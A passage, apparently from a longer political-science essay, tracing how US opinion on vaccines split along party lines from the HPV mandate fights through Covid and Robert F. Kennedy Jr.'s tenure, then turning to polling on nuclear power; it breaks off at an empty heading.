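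The result on compulsion is stronger, because 28 percent favoured parental choice. Many of them must have thought vaccines safe. *Anti-vaccination beliefs don't follow the usual conservative and liberal lines* (McCoy 2017), an article for a general audience, suggests that they were expressing a view of government. A third of people dissatisfied with the country's direction favoured parental choice, compared with 23 percent of the satisfied, and conservatives under Obama were overwhelmingly dissatisfied. This resembles the pattern Zaller found for the budget deficit, which worried whichever party was out of the White House. It also looks like intrinsic fit, since conservatives have long resisted government interference in family decisions. But there was no gap in 2009, when Obama had just taken office, which suggests that something had to activate this value.

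### Hepatitis B and HPV

Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses had very different receptions. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) endorsed vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer, and most states began requiring the vaccine for school, usually through rules written by health officials. Human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer. In June 2006 federal regulators approved Gardasil, an HPV vaccine made by Merck, and the CDC recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, before they were likely to be exposed to the virus.

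Merck then paid for a national campaign to make states require the vaccine for school. The campaign was run partly through Women in Government, an association of female state legislators. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered the first state mandate. Journalists soon reported that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. Merck stopped lobbying for mandates that month. The Texas legislature overturned the order, and Perry dropped his pledge to veto its decision. New Mexico's legislature passed a mandate, but its Democratic governor, Bill Richardson, vetoed it. Only Virginia, where Merck planned a factory, and the District of Columbia adopted one in those years.

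Kahan argues that Merck's choices caused the conflict over the HPV vaccine. The company sought fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. For HPV, that meant cervical cancer, so the first approval covered only girls. Merck then took its case to state legislatures, where politicians had a reason to choose sides, instead of leaving the decision to health officials. Parents therefore first heard of the vaccine through partisan news rather than from their children's doctors. Kahan thinks Merck was hurrying to dominate the market before GlaxoSmithKline could win approval for its rival vaccine, Cervarix.

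*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) adds that religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if there were no mandates. If so, the same people with the same values could have accepted the vaccine under a different procedure. This supports path dependence, although the decisive early actor was a company, not a politician.

Critics can reply that the HPV vaccine was divisive because it involved young girls and sex. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, calls this explanation "not wrong" but incomplete, since it should also apply to hepatitis B. It applies less to hepatitis B, which also spreads through blood and from mother to baby. In 1991 the CDC recommended vaccinating infants against it, and most parents could agree to that without thinking about a daughter's future sex life. The two cases therefore differ in more than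 the procedure, which makes them a weak natural experiment.

The hepatitis B vaccine also had opponents. France suspended vaccination in schools in 1998 over fears of multiple sclerosis, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on the vaccine's safety in 1999. These disputes were about side effects and did not divide the American parties, so they do not contradict Kahan's main point. They do show that quiet procedures did not prevent all the alarm.

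Kahan's comparison of vaccination rates is less convincing. More than 90 percent of children had the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators fought over HPV, but by 2013 only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV course. Schools in most states required the hepatitis B vaccine but not the HPV vaccine, so the difference reflects compulsion as well as trust. *Cultural values sway public risk perception of HPV vaccine*, in Oncology NEWS International, lists medical reasons to hesitate over the new vaccine alongside the cultural ones. Gardasil did not protect against the strains that cause about 30 percent of cervical cancers, and doctors knew little about its long-term effects, so someone could support the vaccine and still think a mandate was premature.

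Perry's order also fits the first-mover theory poorly. He was the first governor to require the vaccine, and religious conservatives trusted him, yet they did not follow him. Other conservatives had already warned against mandates, and news of Merck's money made his motives suspect. When he ran for president in 2011, his Republican rival Michele Bachmann attacked him over the order in a debate. An early cue may have little effect when a group hears the opposite from people it trusts as much.

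Rhode Island later tried the quieter route that Kahan recommends. Its health officials used an administrative rule, which took effect in 2015, to add the HPV vaccine to the list of vaccines required for school. Some parents organised against the rule, but it stayed in place.

### Four invented experts

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) describes a 2007 experiment that tested how much the dispute over the vaccine depended on who was speaking. The researchers surveyed 1,538 American adults whose values they had already measured on two scales, one from hierarchical (favouring traditional roles and ranks) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see the most danger in vaccinating all girls, because it seemed to them to condone early sex and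 intrude on family decisions, and egalitarian communitarians to see the least.

One group of 254 people read only that public health experts disagreed about the vaccine. Another 252 read two short, unattributed arguments, one for vaccination and one against it. The remaining 1,032 read the same arguments, each presented with a fictional professor's photograph and list of books. There were four professors, one for each combination of values. The hierarchical individualist's books included *The War on American Manhood*, and the egalitarian communitarian's included *People Before Profit!* The researchers had tested the photographs and titles on other people to check that readers guessed the intended values. They assigned professors to arguments at random, so a traditionalist might argue for the vaccine and a feminist against it.

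Participants answered seven questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more perceived risk. The table gives the researchers' estimates for people with moderately strong values of each kind.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
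| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's own professor made the argument it was inclined to accept | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each side's own professor made the argument it was inclined to reject | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced information made both groups more worried and pushed them further apart. When the professors argued the sides people expected of them, the gap was five times its original size. When they swapped arguments, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The pattern was similar for the other two combinations of values when professors argued for and against the vaccine.

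These results support the idea that cues matter, but they do not show that cues can make either side the one that worries about a given risk. When an egalitarian professor opposed the vaccine and a traditionalist defended it, the two groups converged, but hierarchical individualists did not become the more supportive group, as they could have if chance alone determined the sides. The groups' values seem to have given them a weak leaning, which the speakers could strengthen or cancel.

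The size of the effect is also uncertain. The figures for the professors are regression estimates rather than averages of people who saw exactly those pairings, and the regression explained only 7 percent of the variation in scores. The professors also took part in August, four months after the other two groups, so comparisons between the first two rows and the last three are less reliable than comparisons among the last three. Participants read a few paragraphs once, while a real campaign lasts for months and includes people they already know.

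### The 2015 measles outbreak

In December 2014 measles began to spread among visitors to Disneyland in California, and the outbreak eventually infected about 125 people. Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey, a Republican preparing to run for president, said parents should have "some measure of choice", as NextDraft's *Parental Misguidance Suggested* reported. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who was also preparing to run as a Republican, argued that most vaccines should be voluntary, according to Reason's *Young People See More Wiggle Room on Vaccinations*. Hillary Clinton replied on Twitter that vaccines work. Other Republican leaders also urged parents to vaccinate, so the party's message was mixed.

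The outbreak made people more favourable to vaccines. *More americans support vaccines* (Norton, 2015) reported in March 2015 on a Harris poll in which 87 percent of adults thought childhood vaccines safe, up from 77 percent the previous July. Support for making them mandatory rose from 77 to 82 percent.

In California, Richard Pan, a Democratic state senator and paediatrician, introduced a bill to end the personal belief exemption, which let parents refuse school vaccines for non-medical reasons. DiResta, who campaigned for the bill, writes in *A Decade After Disneyland* that it polled well, but that its opponents dominated social media and some legislators received threats. Kennedy, still a Democrat, came to California to screen a film about mercury in vaccines, and sought help from the Nation of Islam, a black religious movement. DiResta credits a bipartisan coalition of legislators with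 passing the bill, although Democrats controlled both houses. Governor Jerry Brown, who had once campaigned against nuclear power, signed it on 30 June 2015. Tim Donnelly, a former Republican assemblyman, then led a failed attempt to force a referendum.

Legislators elsewhere did begin to divide by party. The sociologist Kevin Estep and his team examined about 1,500 vaccine bills and 230 votes in state legislatures between 1995 and 2020. In *Creighton University research shows fast-growing political divide over childhood vaccine policies* (Gonzalez 2022), Estep said that about ten years earlier, legislators' party had not reliably predicted their votes on vaccines. Critics had at first stressed safety, but turned to parental rights as evidence against their claims accumulated. Estep sees the California law as a turning point, because critics could present it as overreach by a liberal state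 with a Democratic governor. A second wave of measles in 2019 deepened the division. In 2019 and 2020, legislators were more likely to vote with their party on vaccines than they had been on abortion in 2011 and 2012.

The shift in the debate from safety to rights probably mattered more than any single speaker, because conservatives have an obvious side on whether the state can overrule parents but not on whether a preservative causes autism. Bills on HPV vaccination were also more partisan than bills on MMR or chickenpox, which fits Kahan's account of Merck's campaign.

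Commentators may have helped attach the issue to a party. In an experiment Kahan reported through the Cultural Cognition Project in 2014, people who read an article presenting vaccine refusal as part of a wider hostility to science began to divide along the same cultural lines as they do on climate change. During the outbreak, the conservative site Hot Air complained in *Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to say measles vaccine is safe* (2015) that journalists were calling vaccine scepticism a "Republican problem". It argued that Republicans objected to mandates, not vaccines, which fits McCoy's analysis.

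On 16 September 2015, Donald Trump linked vaccines to autism in a Republican presidential debate. He said an employee's child had become autistic after a vaccination. He favoured vaccines, he said, but wanted doctors to give smaller doses over a longer period. Ben Carson, a retired neurosurgeon and rival candidate, replied that research had found no link, but agreed that doctors gave too many vaccines too close together. Trump had said similar things on Twitter for years, but as a leading candidate he now reached a much larger audience.

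Republican voters do not seem to have followed him at first. Gallup found that 52 percent of them called childhood vaccination extremely important in both 2015 and 2019, while the Democratic figure rose from 59 to 67 percent, widening the partisan gap from 7 points to 15, according to The Hill's *Fewer Americans now view childhood vaccines as important*. *Vast Majority of Americans Say Benefits of Childhood Vaccines Outweigh Risks* (Funk, Kennedy and Hefferon, 2017) reported that, in a 2016 Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same views of the MMR vaccine's risks and benefits and were about equally likely to support requiring it for school.

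The division over compulsory vaccination predates the events of 2015, since Pew's survey recorded the 11-point gap in August 2014, four months before anyone caught measles at Disneyland. Those events may have started dividing state legislators by party, and perhaps gave Democratic voters a reason to defend vaccines more firmly. Trump did not keep up his early message. In April 2019, during the largest American measles outbreak in 25 years, he told reporters that children had to get their shots.

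## Vaccines, 2020 to 2026

When the coronavirus reached the United States in early 2020, Republicans were somewhat less enthusiastic than Democrats about childhood vaccination, but most people in both parties supported the vaccines and school vaccination requirements. By 2025, doubt about vaccines in general was far more common among Republicans, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent most of his life as a Democrat, was running the health department for a Republican president.

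### A gap of 24 points

Caitlin McMurtry, who studies health policy at Washington University in St. Louis, collected 170 polls on 13 disease outbreaks, starting with polio in 1954, answered by more than 158,000 Democrats and Republicans in total. Before Covid, the share of each party's members unlikely to take a vaccine against the disease in question differed by less than 2 percentage points. During Covid, it differed by nearly 24. The gap in the share very concerned about infection grew from about 5 points to nearly 25, with Democrats more worried, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *COVID-19 Revealed Record-High Political Divides in Public Health* (2025).

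The parties were drifting apart on many subjects, which could account for part of the change. McMurtry adjusted for that drift and still found a "discrete jump", according to *Polarization around vaccine hesitancy was 12 times greater than past outbreaks*, from the Brown School at Washington University in St. Louis. She estimates that polarisation during Covid was between 1.1 and 14.9 times the level that earlier trends would predict, and the low end of that range is barely a jump. About 71 percent of the hesitancy polls concerned Covid, which leaves few on earlier outbreaks. Still, the old gap was so small that ordinary polarisation probably explains only a minor part of the rise.

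Matt Motta, who studies anti-science attitudes at Boston University, dates the split to 24 March 2020, when Trump said on Fox News that life should return to normal by Easter, less than three weeks away. No vaccine existed yet, but Motta argued in Michigan Public's *COVID gave rise to vaccine skepticism* (2025) that people who thought the disease mild had little reason to want one. Gallup's figures from July 2020 fit his account. That month, 81 percent of Democrats said they would take an approved vaccine if it were free, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, even though a Republican president was spending billions of dollars to develop vaccines through Operation Warp Speed.

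On this account, Trump's early cue about the disease shaped his supporters' opinion of the vaccine. But the first wave hit Democratic cities such as New York hardest, and many conservatives objected to closing churches and businesses, so some Republicans would have played down the disease even without his cue.

### From Covid shots to childhood vaccines

Some people also lost faith in the shots that children had received for decades. McMurtry's polls cannot show this because they measured willingness to take a vaccine during an outbreak. The argument over Covid vaccines soon became one about compulsion, on which conservatives already had a clear position. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or weekly tests, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule the following January. Dan Salmon, who directs the Institute for Vaccine Safety at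 Johns Hopkins University, thinks the rule "backfired in a lot of ways" because people felt the government was forcing them.

*COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes* (Lunz Trujillo, Green and colleagues, 2024) explains why this kind of objection spreads to other vaccines. Someone who objects on grounds of personal freedom can apply the same principle to every vaccine, while someone who thinks the Covid vaccine is too new has no reason to doubt the measles vaccine.

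Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked people about two vaccines still in trials, one against Lyme disease and one against cancer. They asked about the Lyme vaccine in April 2020, months before anyone could refuse a Covid shot. People who went on to refuse the Covid vaccine were 41 percentage points more likely to refuse the Lyme vaccine, even after the researchers controlled for the belief that childhood vaccines cause autism, but this may reflect a general distrust of medicine that people already had.

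Long-running polls are better evidence that doubt spread. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports Gallup's latest poll, from October 2026, and *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) covers it in more detail. Good Authority's *How the GOP became the party of vaccine hesitancy* (2024) provides earlier Gallup results and two YouGov polls on autism, and Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) provides the answers on the MMR vaccine. The figures are percentages.

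| Opinion | Republicans before Covid | Republicans since | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination is extremely important | 52 (2019) | 26 (2024), 27 (2026) | 67 in 2019, little changed by 2024 | Good Authority; Walker |
| Government should require childhood vaccination | 53 (2019) | 36 (2024) | About 70 in both years | Good Authority |
| Schools should require the MMR vaccine | 79 (2019) | 57 (2023), 52 (2025) | Stable, a solid majority | Pew Research Center |
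| MMR's benefits outweigh its risks | 91 (2016) | 78 (2025) | 92 in 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| Vaccines cause autism | 9 (2013) | 27 (2021) | 11 in both years | Good Authority |

The 27 percent in the first row is almost certainly the share of Republicans choosing "extremely" important alone, because the 52 percent that the article compares it with counts only that answer. Walker describes the 27 percent as the share choosing either "extremely" or "very" important. The two autism questions are also worded differently, which may account for part of the rise between them.

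Republican support for vaccine requirements fell more than Republican opinion of the vaccines themselves. Nearly four in five Republicans still think the benefits of MMR outweigh the risks, but barely half think schools should require it. Belief that vaccines cause autism also spread on the right, so dislike of compulsion does not fully explain the change. In the October 2026 poll, 93 percent of Democrats rejected the statement that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, compared with 61 percent of Republicans.

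Americans as a whole had not become more fearful of childhood vaccines than they were before the pandemic. In *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 57 percent of adults called them very safe, compared with 54 percent in 2019 and 70 percent in 2022. However, Gallup found that the share who considered childhood vaccination extremely or very important fell from 84 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2026.

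Parents' behaviour also changed. In the health records that Morton and colleagues matched to party registration, the gap between the parties in recorded vaccine refusals reached 9.2 percentage points for children born in 2021, though the uncertainty range is about 4 to 14 points. The records do not show which vaccine a parent turned down, so some refusals may have been for Covid or flu shots. The gap was 3.3 points wider in states that let parents opt out for non-medical reasons.

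### Changed minds or changed parties

The gap could have widened because Republicans lost faith in vaccines or because people who had lost faith became Republicans. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* examines this question using a panel from the American National Election Studies, which interviewed the same people in 2016 and 2020. The second interviews took place before most Americans could get a Covid vaccine, so the panel can separate changes that came before the fight over the shots from later ones. The paper starts from the premise that voters following their party's leaders cannot explain the whole shift, since Republican leaders sent inconsistent messages about vaccines.

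The parties began to divide over childhood vaccination before the pandemic, as Democrats grew more enthusiastic about it and Republican views stayed the same. After 2019, the Republican figure in Gallup's polls fell by half, while the Democratic figure hardly moved. Covid can explain only the Republican decline.

Lunz Trujillo and colleagues have the most direct evidence on who changed their views or their party during the pandemic. They surveyed more than 20,000 Americans in most waves of an online study, and some people answered in both December 2020 and March 2022. Among 397 of these, people who leaned Republican in 2020 became more sceptical of vaccines in general, relative to Democrats. In a larger group of about 1,000, people who were sceptical in 2020 were no more likely than others to move towards the Republicans. Party changed opinions on vaccines, much as it had changed Swedish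 voters' opinions in the nuclear referendum.

The result covers only 15 months, a period in which few people change party, and the sample was not random. In these surveys the gap widened largely because Democrats and independents grew less sceptical, while Republicans ended about where they had started. Gallup's long series shows the opposite pattern, possibly because much of the Republican change came before December 2020 or after March 2022.

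*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on how party cues affect views of an unfamiliar vaccine. Some American adults read false claims about the vaccine, and others read the same claims followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The false claims made people in both parties think the vaccine more harmful, by similar amounts. The correction helped only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party. So Republicans do not seem to be more gullible about vaccines than Democrats, but they had heard fewer corrections from people they trusted. Each reader saw a correction from only one party's leaders, with nobody on the same side contradicting them, whereas people on Trump's own side contradicted him when he tried to persuade Republicans to take the Covid vaccines.

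### If Trump had won in 2020

Partisans tend to distrust vaccines when the other party holds the White House. The political scientist Masha Krupenkin found that Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the smallpox vaccine under George W. Bush, and that Republicans were more sceptical of the swine flu and MMR vaccines under Obama. If this were the only factor, Democrats would have been the ones doubting Covid vaccines had Trump begun a second term in 2021.

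For a few weeks before the 2020 election, it seemed possible that Democrats would become the party more wary of COVID-19 vaccines. Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the vote on 3 November. In early September Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take his word for its safety. Biden said he trusted vaccines and scientists but not Trump. New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, said his state would review any vaccine itself. Carpenter (2024) describes the scientific evaluation of the vaccines as colliding with a national election.

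In Gallup's polls, the share of Democratic voters willing to take an approved vaccine fell from 78 percent in August to 53 percent in late September, close to the Republican figure of 49 percent. The drop followed both the politicians' warnings and Trump's own remarks, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

The doubt faded quickly. In the October vice-presidential debate, Harris said she would be first in line if doctors such as Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, recommended the vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers for two months of safety data, which made approval before the election very unlikely. Gallup's figure for Democrats had recovered to about 69 percent by the end of October. Trump was still president and might have won again, so the recovery did not depend on his defeat. Democrats had wanted someone other than Trump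 to vouch for the vaccine, and in a second Trump term they would probably still have heard from Fauci, the manufacturers and their own governors.

The counterfactual also depends on whether Republicans would have accepted a vaccine that Trump could claim as his own. At a rally in Alabama in August 2021 he recommended the vaccines, some of the crowd booed, and he added that people had their freedoms. By late 2023, 66 percent of Republicans had received a Covid vaccine, compared with 91 percent of Democrats. Other Republican politicians had decided it was safer to keep quiet. As the Republican pollster Glen Bolger described their view in Public Opinion Strategies' *In the News*, there was no need to "tick off a significant portion of our base".

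A simple theory of cues does not easily explain Trump's failure, because no Republican had more influence over the party's voters. But he spoke up late and hedged, while conservative broadcasters and activists were giving the opposite message. Conservative parents had ignored Rick Perry's order on the HPV vaccine for similar reasons. A leader's cue seems to move supporters most when others on the same side repeat it, as commentators did for Nixon's price controls.

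If Trump had won in 2020, he would have had more influence as president than he had as a former president, and his administration would probably not have ordered employers to require the shots. With him in office instead of Biden, and without that order, the gap between the parties would probably have been smaller. After Biden's inauguration, refusal fell faster in states that had voted for him. In Britain, where a Conservative government ran a popular vaccination programme, polls generally found Conservative voters at least as willing as Labour voters to be vaccinated, so right-wing voters had no fixed objection. But American Republicans were already much more reluctant than Democrats in July 2020, while Trump was president, so a Trump victory probably would not have reversed the division.

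### Kennedy changes camps

Kennedy is the son of a Democratic attorney general and the nephew of a Democratic president. He led Children's Health Defense, an organisation that campaigned against vaccines, and sought Trump's support for its cause long before 2024. In January 2017 he met Trump, then president-elect, and told reporters that Trump had asked him to chair a commission on vaccine safety. Trump's team said Trump had decided nothing, and the commission never formed. Republican and Democratic voters held similar views of vaccines at the time, so Trump had little to gain by pursuing the idea.

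Before the pandemic, most activists in the anti-vaccine movement were women, many of them mothers worried about their own children. Protests against masks and stay-at-home orders then brought in more men and conservatives. Kennedy's message changed less than his audience did. His 2021 book attacking Fauci became a bestseller, and he spoke at a rally against mandates in Washington in January 2022.

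He was still a Democrat when he announced in April 2023 that he would challenge Biden for the party's presidential nomination. In polls that year, Republicans viewed him more favorably than Democrats did. He had no realistic chance of winning the nomination from voters who strongly supported vaccines, and in October he became an independent. In August 2024, with about 5 percent support in national polls, he suspended his campaign and endorsed Trump. The press reported that month that he had also sought a meeting with Harris, by then the Democratic nominee, about a post in her administration, and that her campaign was not interested.

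In July 2024, a month before Kennedy endorsed Trump, Gallup found that only 26 percent of Republicans thought childhood vaccination extremely important. Republican voters had already moved towards Kennedy's views when he joined them, so he was not the source of their doubts.

Trump chose Kennedy as health secretary that November. In February 2025 the Senate confirmed him 52 to 48. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who had polio as a child, was the only Republican to vote against him. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a doctor and the Republican whose vote Kennedy most needed in committee, supported him after he received assurances about vaccine policy. Michigan Public reported that Kennedy had promised a senator he would not change the childhood vaccination schedule.

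### Kennedy in office

Kennedy began to break with established vaccine policy within weeks. He announced that a commission would examine the childhood schedule, and his department hired a vaccine sceptic to re-examine the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Peter Marks, the top vaccine official at the Food and Drug Administration, left under pressure in March 2025 and accused Kennedy of wanting "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". In May the government stopped recommending Covid shots for healthy children and pregnant women. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed replacements, several of them critics of vaccination.

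The biggest change came in January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. Opponents sued, and a federal judge was about to rule when experts gathered for the briefing recorded in KFF's *Vaccine Policy Event Transcript* (2026). The judge later put most of the administration's measures on hold temporarily. In the autumn Trump signed an executive order calling for further changes, including splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots over several visits. He had argued for smaller doses over a longer period in the 2015 primary debate, and by 2026 he had a health secretary willing to act on the idea.

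States moved in opposite directions on vaccine policy. Idaho passed a law in 2025 that stops most businesses and schools from requiring medical treatments, including vaccines. In September that year, Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements, although the legislature would have to repeal some of them. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice instead of relying on the CDC. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates, rising exemptions from school rules and a major return of measles in the same period. Vaccination rates were already falling before Kennedy took office, so his policies cannot have started the decline.

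These events partly test the idea that people distrust whatever the other party's officials recommend. Public trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77 percent in spring 2025 to 50 percent a year later, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. A February poll by KFF (2026) found trust in the agency at its lowest since the pandemic. Democrats lost faith in the agency once Kennedy controlled it, but not in vaccines, so their views on vaccines by then depended on more than who was in power.

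### Republicans disagree

Kennedy's policies divided Republican politicians. Cassidy called for the new advisory panel to postpone a meeting in September 2025, and he and John Barrasso of Wyoming, another Republican doctor, questioned Kennedy sharply at a Senate hearing that month. Cassidy asked whether Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for Operation Warp Speed. Kennedy said he did, although Kennedy had campaigned against the vaccines the programme produced and had just cancelled about $500 million of research into the technology used in the main ones. Trump responded to Florida's announcement by saying that some vaccines simply work and that people should use them.

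State legislators disagreed as well. West Virginia was one of the few states without a religious exemption from school vaccine rules. In January 2025 its Republican governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered officials to allow one, but in March the heavily Republican House of Delegates rejected a bill to write it into law.

Polls show that committed vaccine doubters are a large minority of Republicans. In a survey reported by Deseret News (2025), 68 percent of Americans, including most 2024 Trump voters, agreed that schools should require vaccines. Republicans are more divided over the Covid vaccine, which 51 percent of them and 81 percent of Democrats called important in a Morning Consult poll (2025). That gap was nearly twice as wide as the gap for the measles or whooping cough vaccines. YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) reports a poll from late November,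 after nearly two years of Kennedy's leadership. A poll published by KFF (2026) in October found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines.

Republican parents are more doubtful than Republicans in general. The 19th (2025) reported that 27 percent of Republican parents were highly confident in the safety of the childhood vaccine schedule, compared with 58 percent of Democratic parents. Parents' views matter more for the spread of disease because parents decide whether their children get the shots.

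### How a faction moves between parties

Kennedy, one of the best-known early speakers against vaccines, was a Democrat who wrote for liberal magazines. Distrust of vaccines still ended up on the right because the anti-vaccine faction and its leader could change sides. The party of a cause's first speakers therefore does not determine which side the cause settles on.

The first condition for the move was that the Democrats had little to offer. Democratic legislators had led the fight to end California's personal belief exemption in 2015, and Democratic voters became firmer supporters of vaccines afterwards. The second condition was that the pandemic gave many Republicans their own reasons to agree with the activists. Kennedy could then offer Trump a small but recognisable bloc of supporters in a close election, in return for control of the department that mattered most to them. In 2017 he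 had brought Trump much the same cause but had no voters to offer.

This is close to Zaller's later account of parties, in which organised groups join a politician's coalition to get commitments. Zaller expected voters to follow, but most of the change in Republican voters' views on vaccines came before Kennedy joined the coalition, and his years in office have added little so far. The share of Republicans calling childhood vaccination extremely important was 26 percent before he joined and 27 percent in October 2026. Their support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools fell 22 points from 2019 to 2023 and another 5 points from 2023 to 2025.

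The faction gained power over policy instead. The government adopted a shorter vaccine schedule that a minority of Republican voters wanted, because Kennedy, who made the appointments, belonged to the movement. He won much less on pesticides, where farmers and manufacturers were already part of the Republican coalition and had more to lose. The party's defenders of vaccines were mainly individual senators and officials, and most of those senators had voted to confirm him.

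## How the American parties moved closer on nuclear power, 1980 to 2026

Opponents of nuclear power could not move to the Republican Party, as opponents of vaccines did, because Republicans had wanted more reactors since the 1970s. They stayed on the left, but most Democratic leaders stopped agreeing with them between about 2005 and 2024. Voters in both parties also became more favourable to nuclear power. The parties' leaders are now much closer on the issue than they were in 1980, but the gap between their voters has narrowed on only one of the main polling questions.

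For years after Three Mile Island, Democratic politicians continued to oppose nuclear power. In 1989 Governor Mario Cuomo of New York agreed to a deal that closed the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which its owner had finished but never put into commercial service. That year voters in Sacramento closed the reactor that Jerry Brown had tried to shut a decade earlier. In 1993 President Clinton listed nuclear power research among the programmes the country no longer needed.

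The public had also become more wary. According to Gallup, the share of Americans willing to have a nuclear plant within five miles of home fell from 42 percent in 1976 to 23 percent in 1986, the year of Chernobyl. In an Associated Press poll reported in 1999, 45 percent supported nuclear power, down 10 points from 1989, although 60 percent thought plants had become safer (*U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1999).

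### What the polls show

Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favour using nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity, and Republicans have typically favoured it more than Democrats have. Pew Research Center has asked since 2016 whether people favour more nuclear plants. The table gives the percentage in favour, mostly from Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, and Pew's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

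| Year | Republicans, use (Gallup) | Democrats, use | Gap | Republicans, more plants (Pew Research Center) | Democrats, more plants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 76 | 54 | 22 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 68 | 42 | 26 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 53 | 34 | 19 | 51 | 38 | 13 |
| 2019 | 65 | 42 | 23 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 53 | 37 | 16 |
| 2022 | 60 | 39 | 21 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 62 | 46 | 16 | 67 | 50 | 17 |
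| 2025 | 74 | 46 | 28 | 69 | 52 | 17 |

Neither series shows the parties moving closer. Gallup's gap was wider in 2025 than in any other year in the table, and its figure for Democrats has never exceeded 54 percent. Pew's gap grew from 13 points to 17. However, ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025) noted that 2025 was the first time Pew had found majorities of both parties in favour, with Democrats at 52 percent.

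The evidence of convergence comes from a different Gallup question, which asks whether the country should put more, less or about the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. According to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 52 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026. That 10-point gap was the narrowest for any of the six. In 2015, according to Riffkin's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%* (2015), the figures were 47 and 24 percent, and only oil divided the parties more.

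Some of this narrowing arises because Gallup's 2026 figures include independents who lean towards a party and its 2015 figures do not. In 2009, when Gallup published results both ways, including these people shrank the gap on using nuclear energy from 22 points to 19, according to its *Support for Nuclear Energy Inches Up to New High*. The gap on emphasis has narrowed by 13 points, mostly through movement among Democrats, and a similar effect would explain only a few of those points.

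Nuclear power also looks less divisive by comparison because the parties have moved apart on natural gas and wind power. In 2013, 79 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats wanted more emphasis on natural gas (Jacobe 2013, *Americans Want More Emphasis on Solar, Wind, Natural Gas*). By 2026 those shares had fallen to 59 and 28 percent. Republican support for wind power had also fallen steeply, and the partisan gap on it had reached 59 points. The parties were already far apart on oil and coal in 2013, and those gaps have not widened.

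Pollsters find different levels of support for nuclear power because they ask different questions. Someone content with the existing reactors can favour using nuclear energy, oppose building more plants, and want about the same emphasis on it as now. In 2026, 26 percent of Americans wanted about the same emphasis. Many Republicans seem to like nuclear power without thinking it needs promoting, which would help explain why 74 percent of Republicans favoured using it in 2025 but only 52 percent wanted more emphasis on it in 2026.

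This reasoning cannot explain why Pew found more Democrats in favour of building more plants in 2025 (52 percent) than Gallup found in favour of using nuclear energy at all (46 percent). The difference probably arises because Pew counts independents who lean Democratic as Democrats and lets its panel members answer online, while Gallup has usually polled by telephone. Trends in answers to one question are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two firms.

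The gap between the parties depends on the wording of the question, even in polls from the same month. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats thought the federal government should encourage nuclear power, a gap of 16 points, up from 10 in 2022. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found no gap, with 84 percent of each party calling it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. But ecoAmerica campaigns on climate change, and a respondent could agree with that statement just because they favor wind power.

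### Democratic leaders change their position

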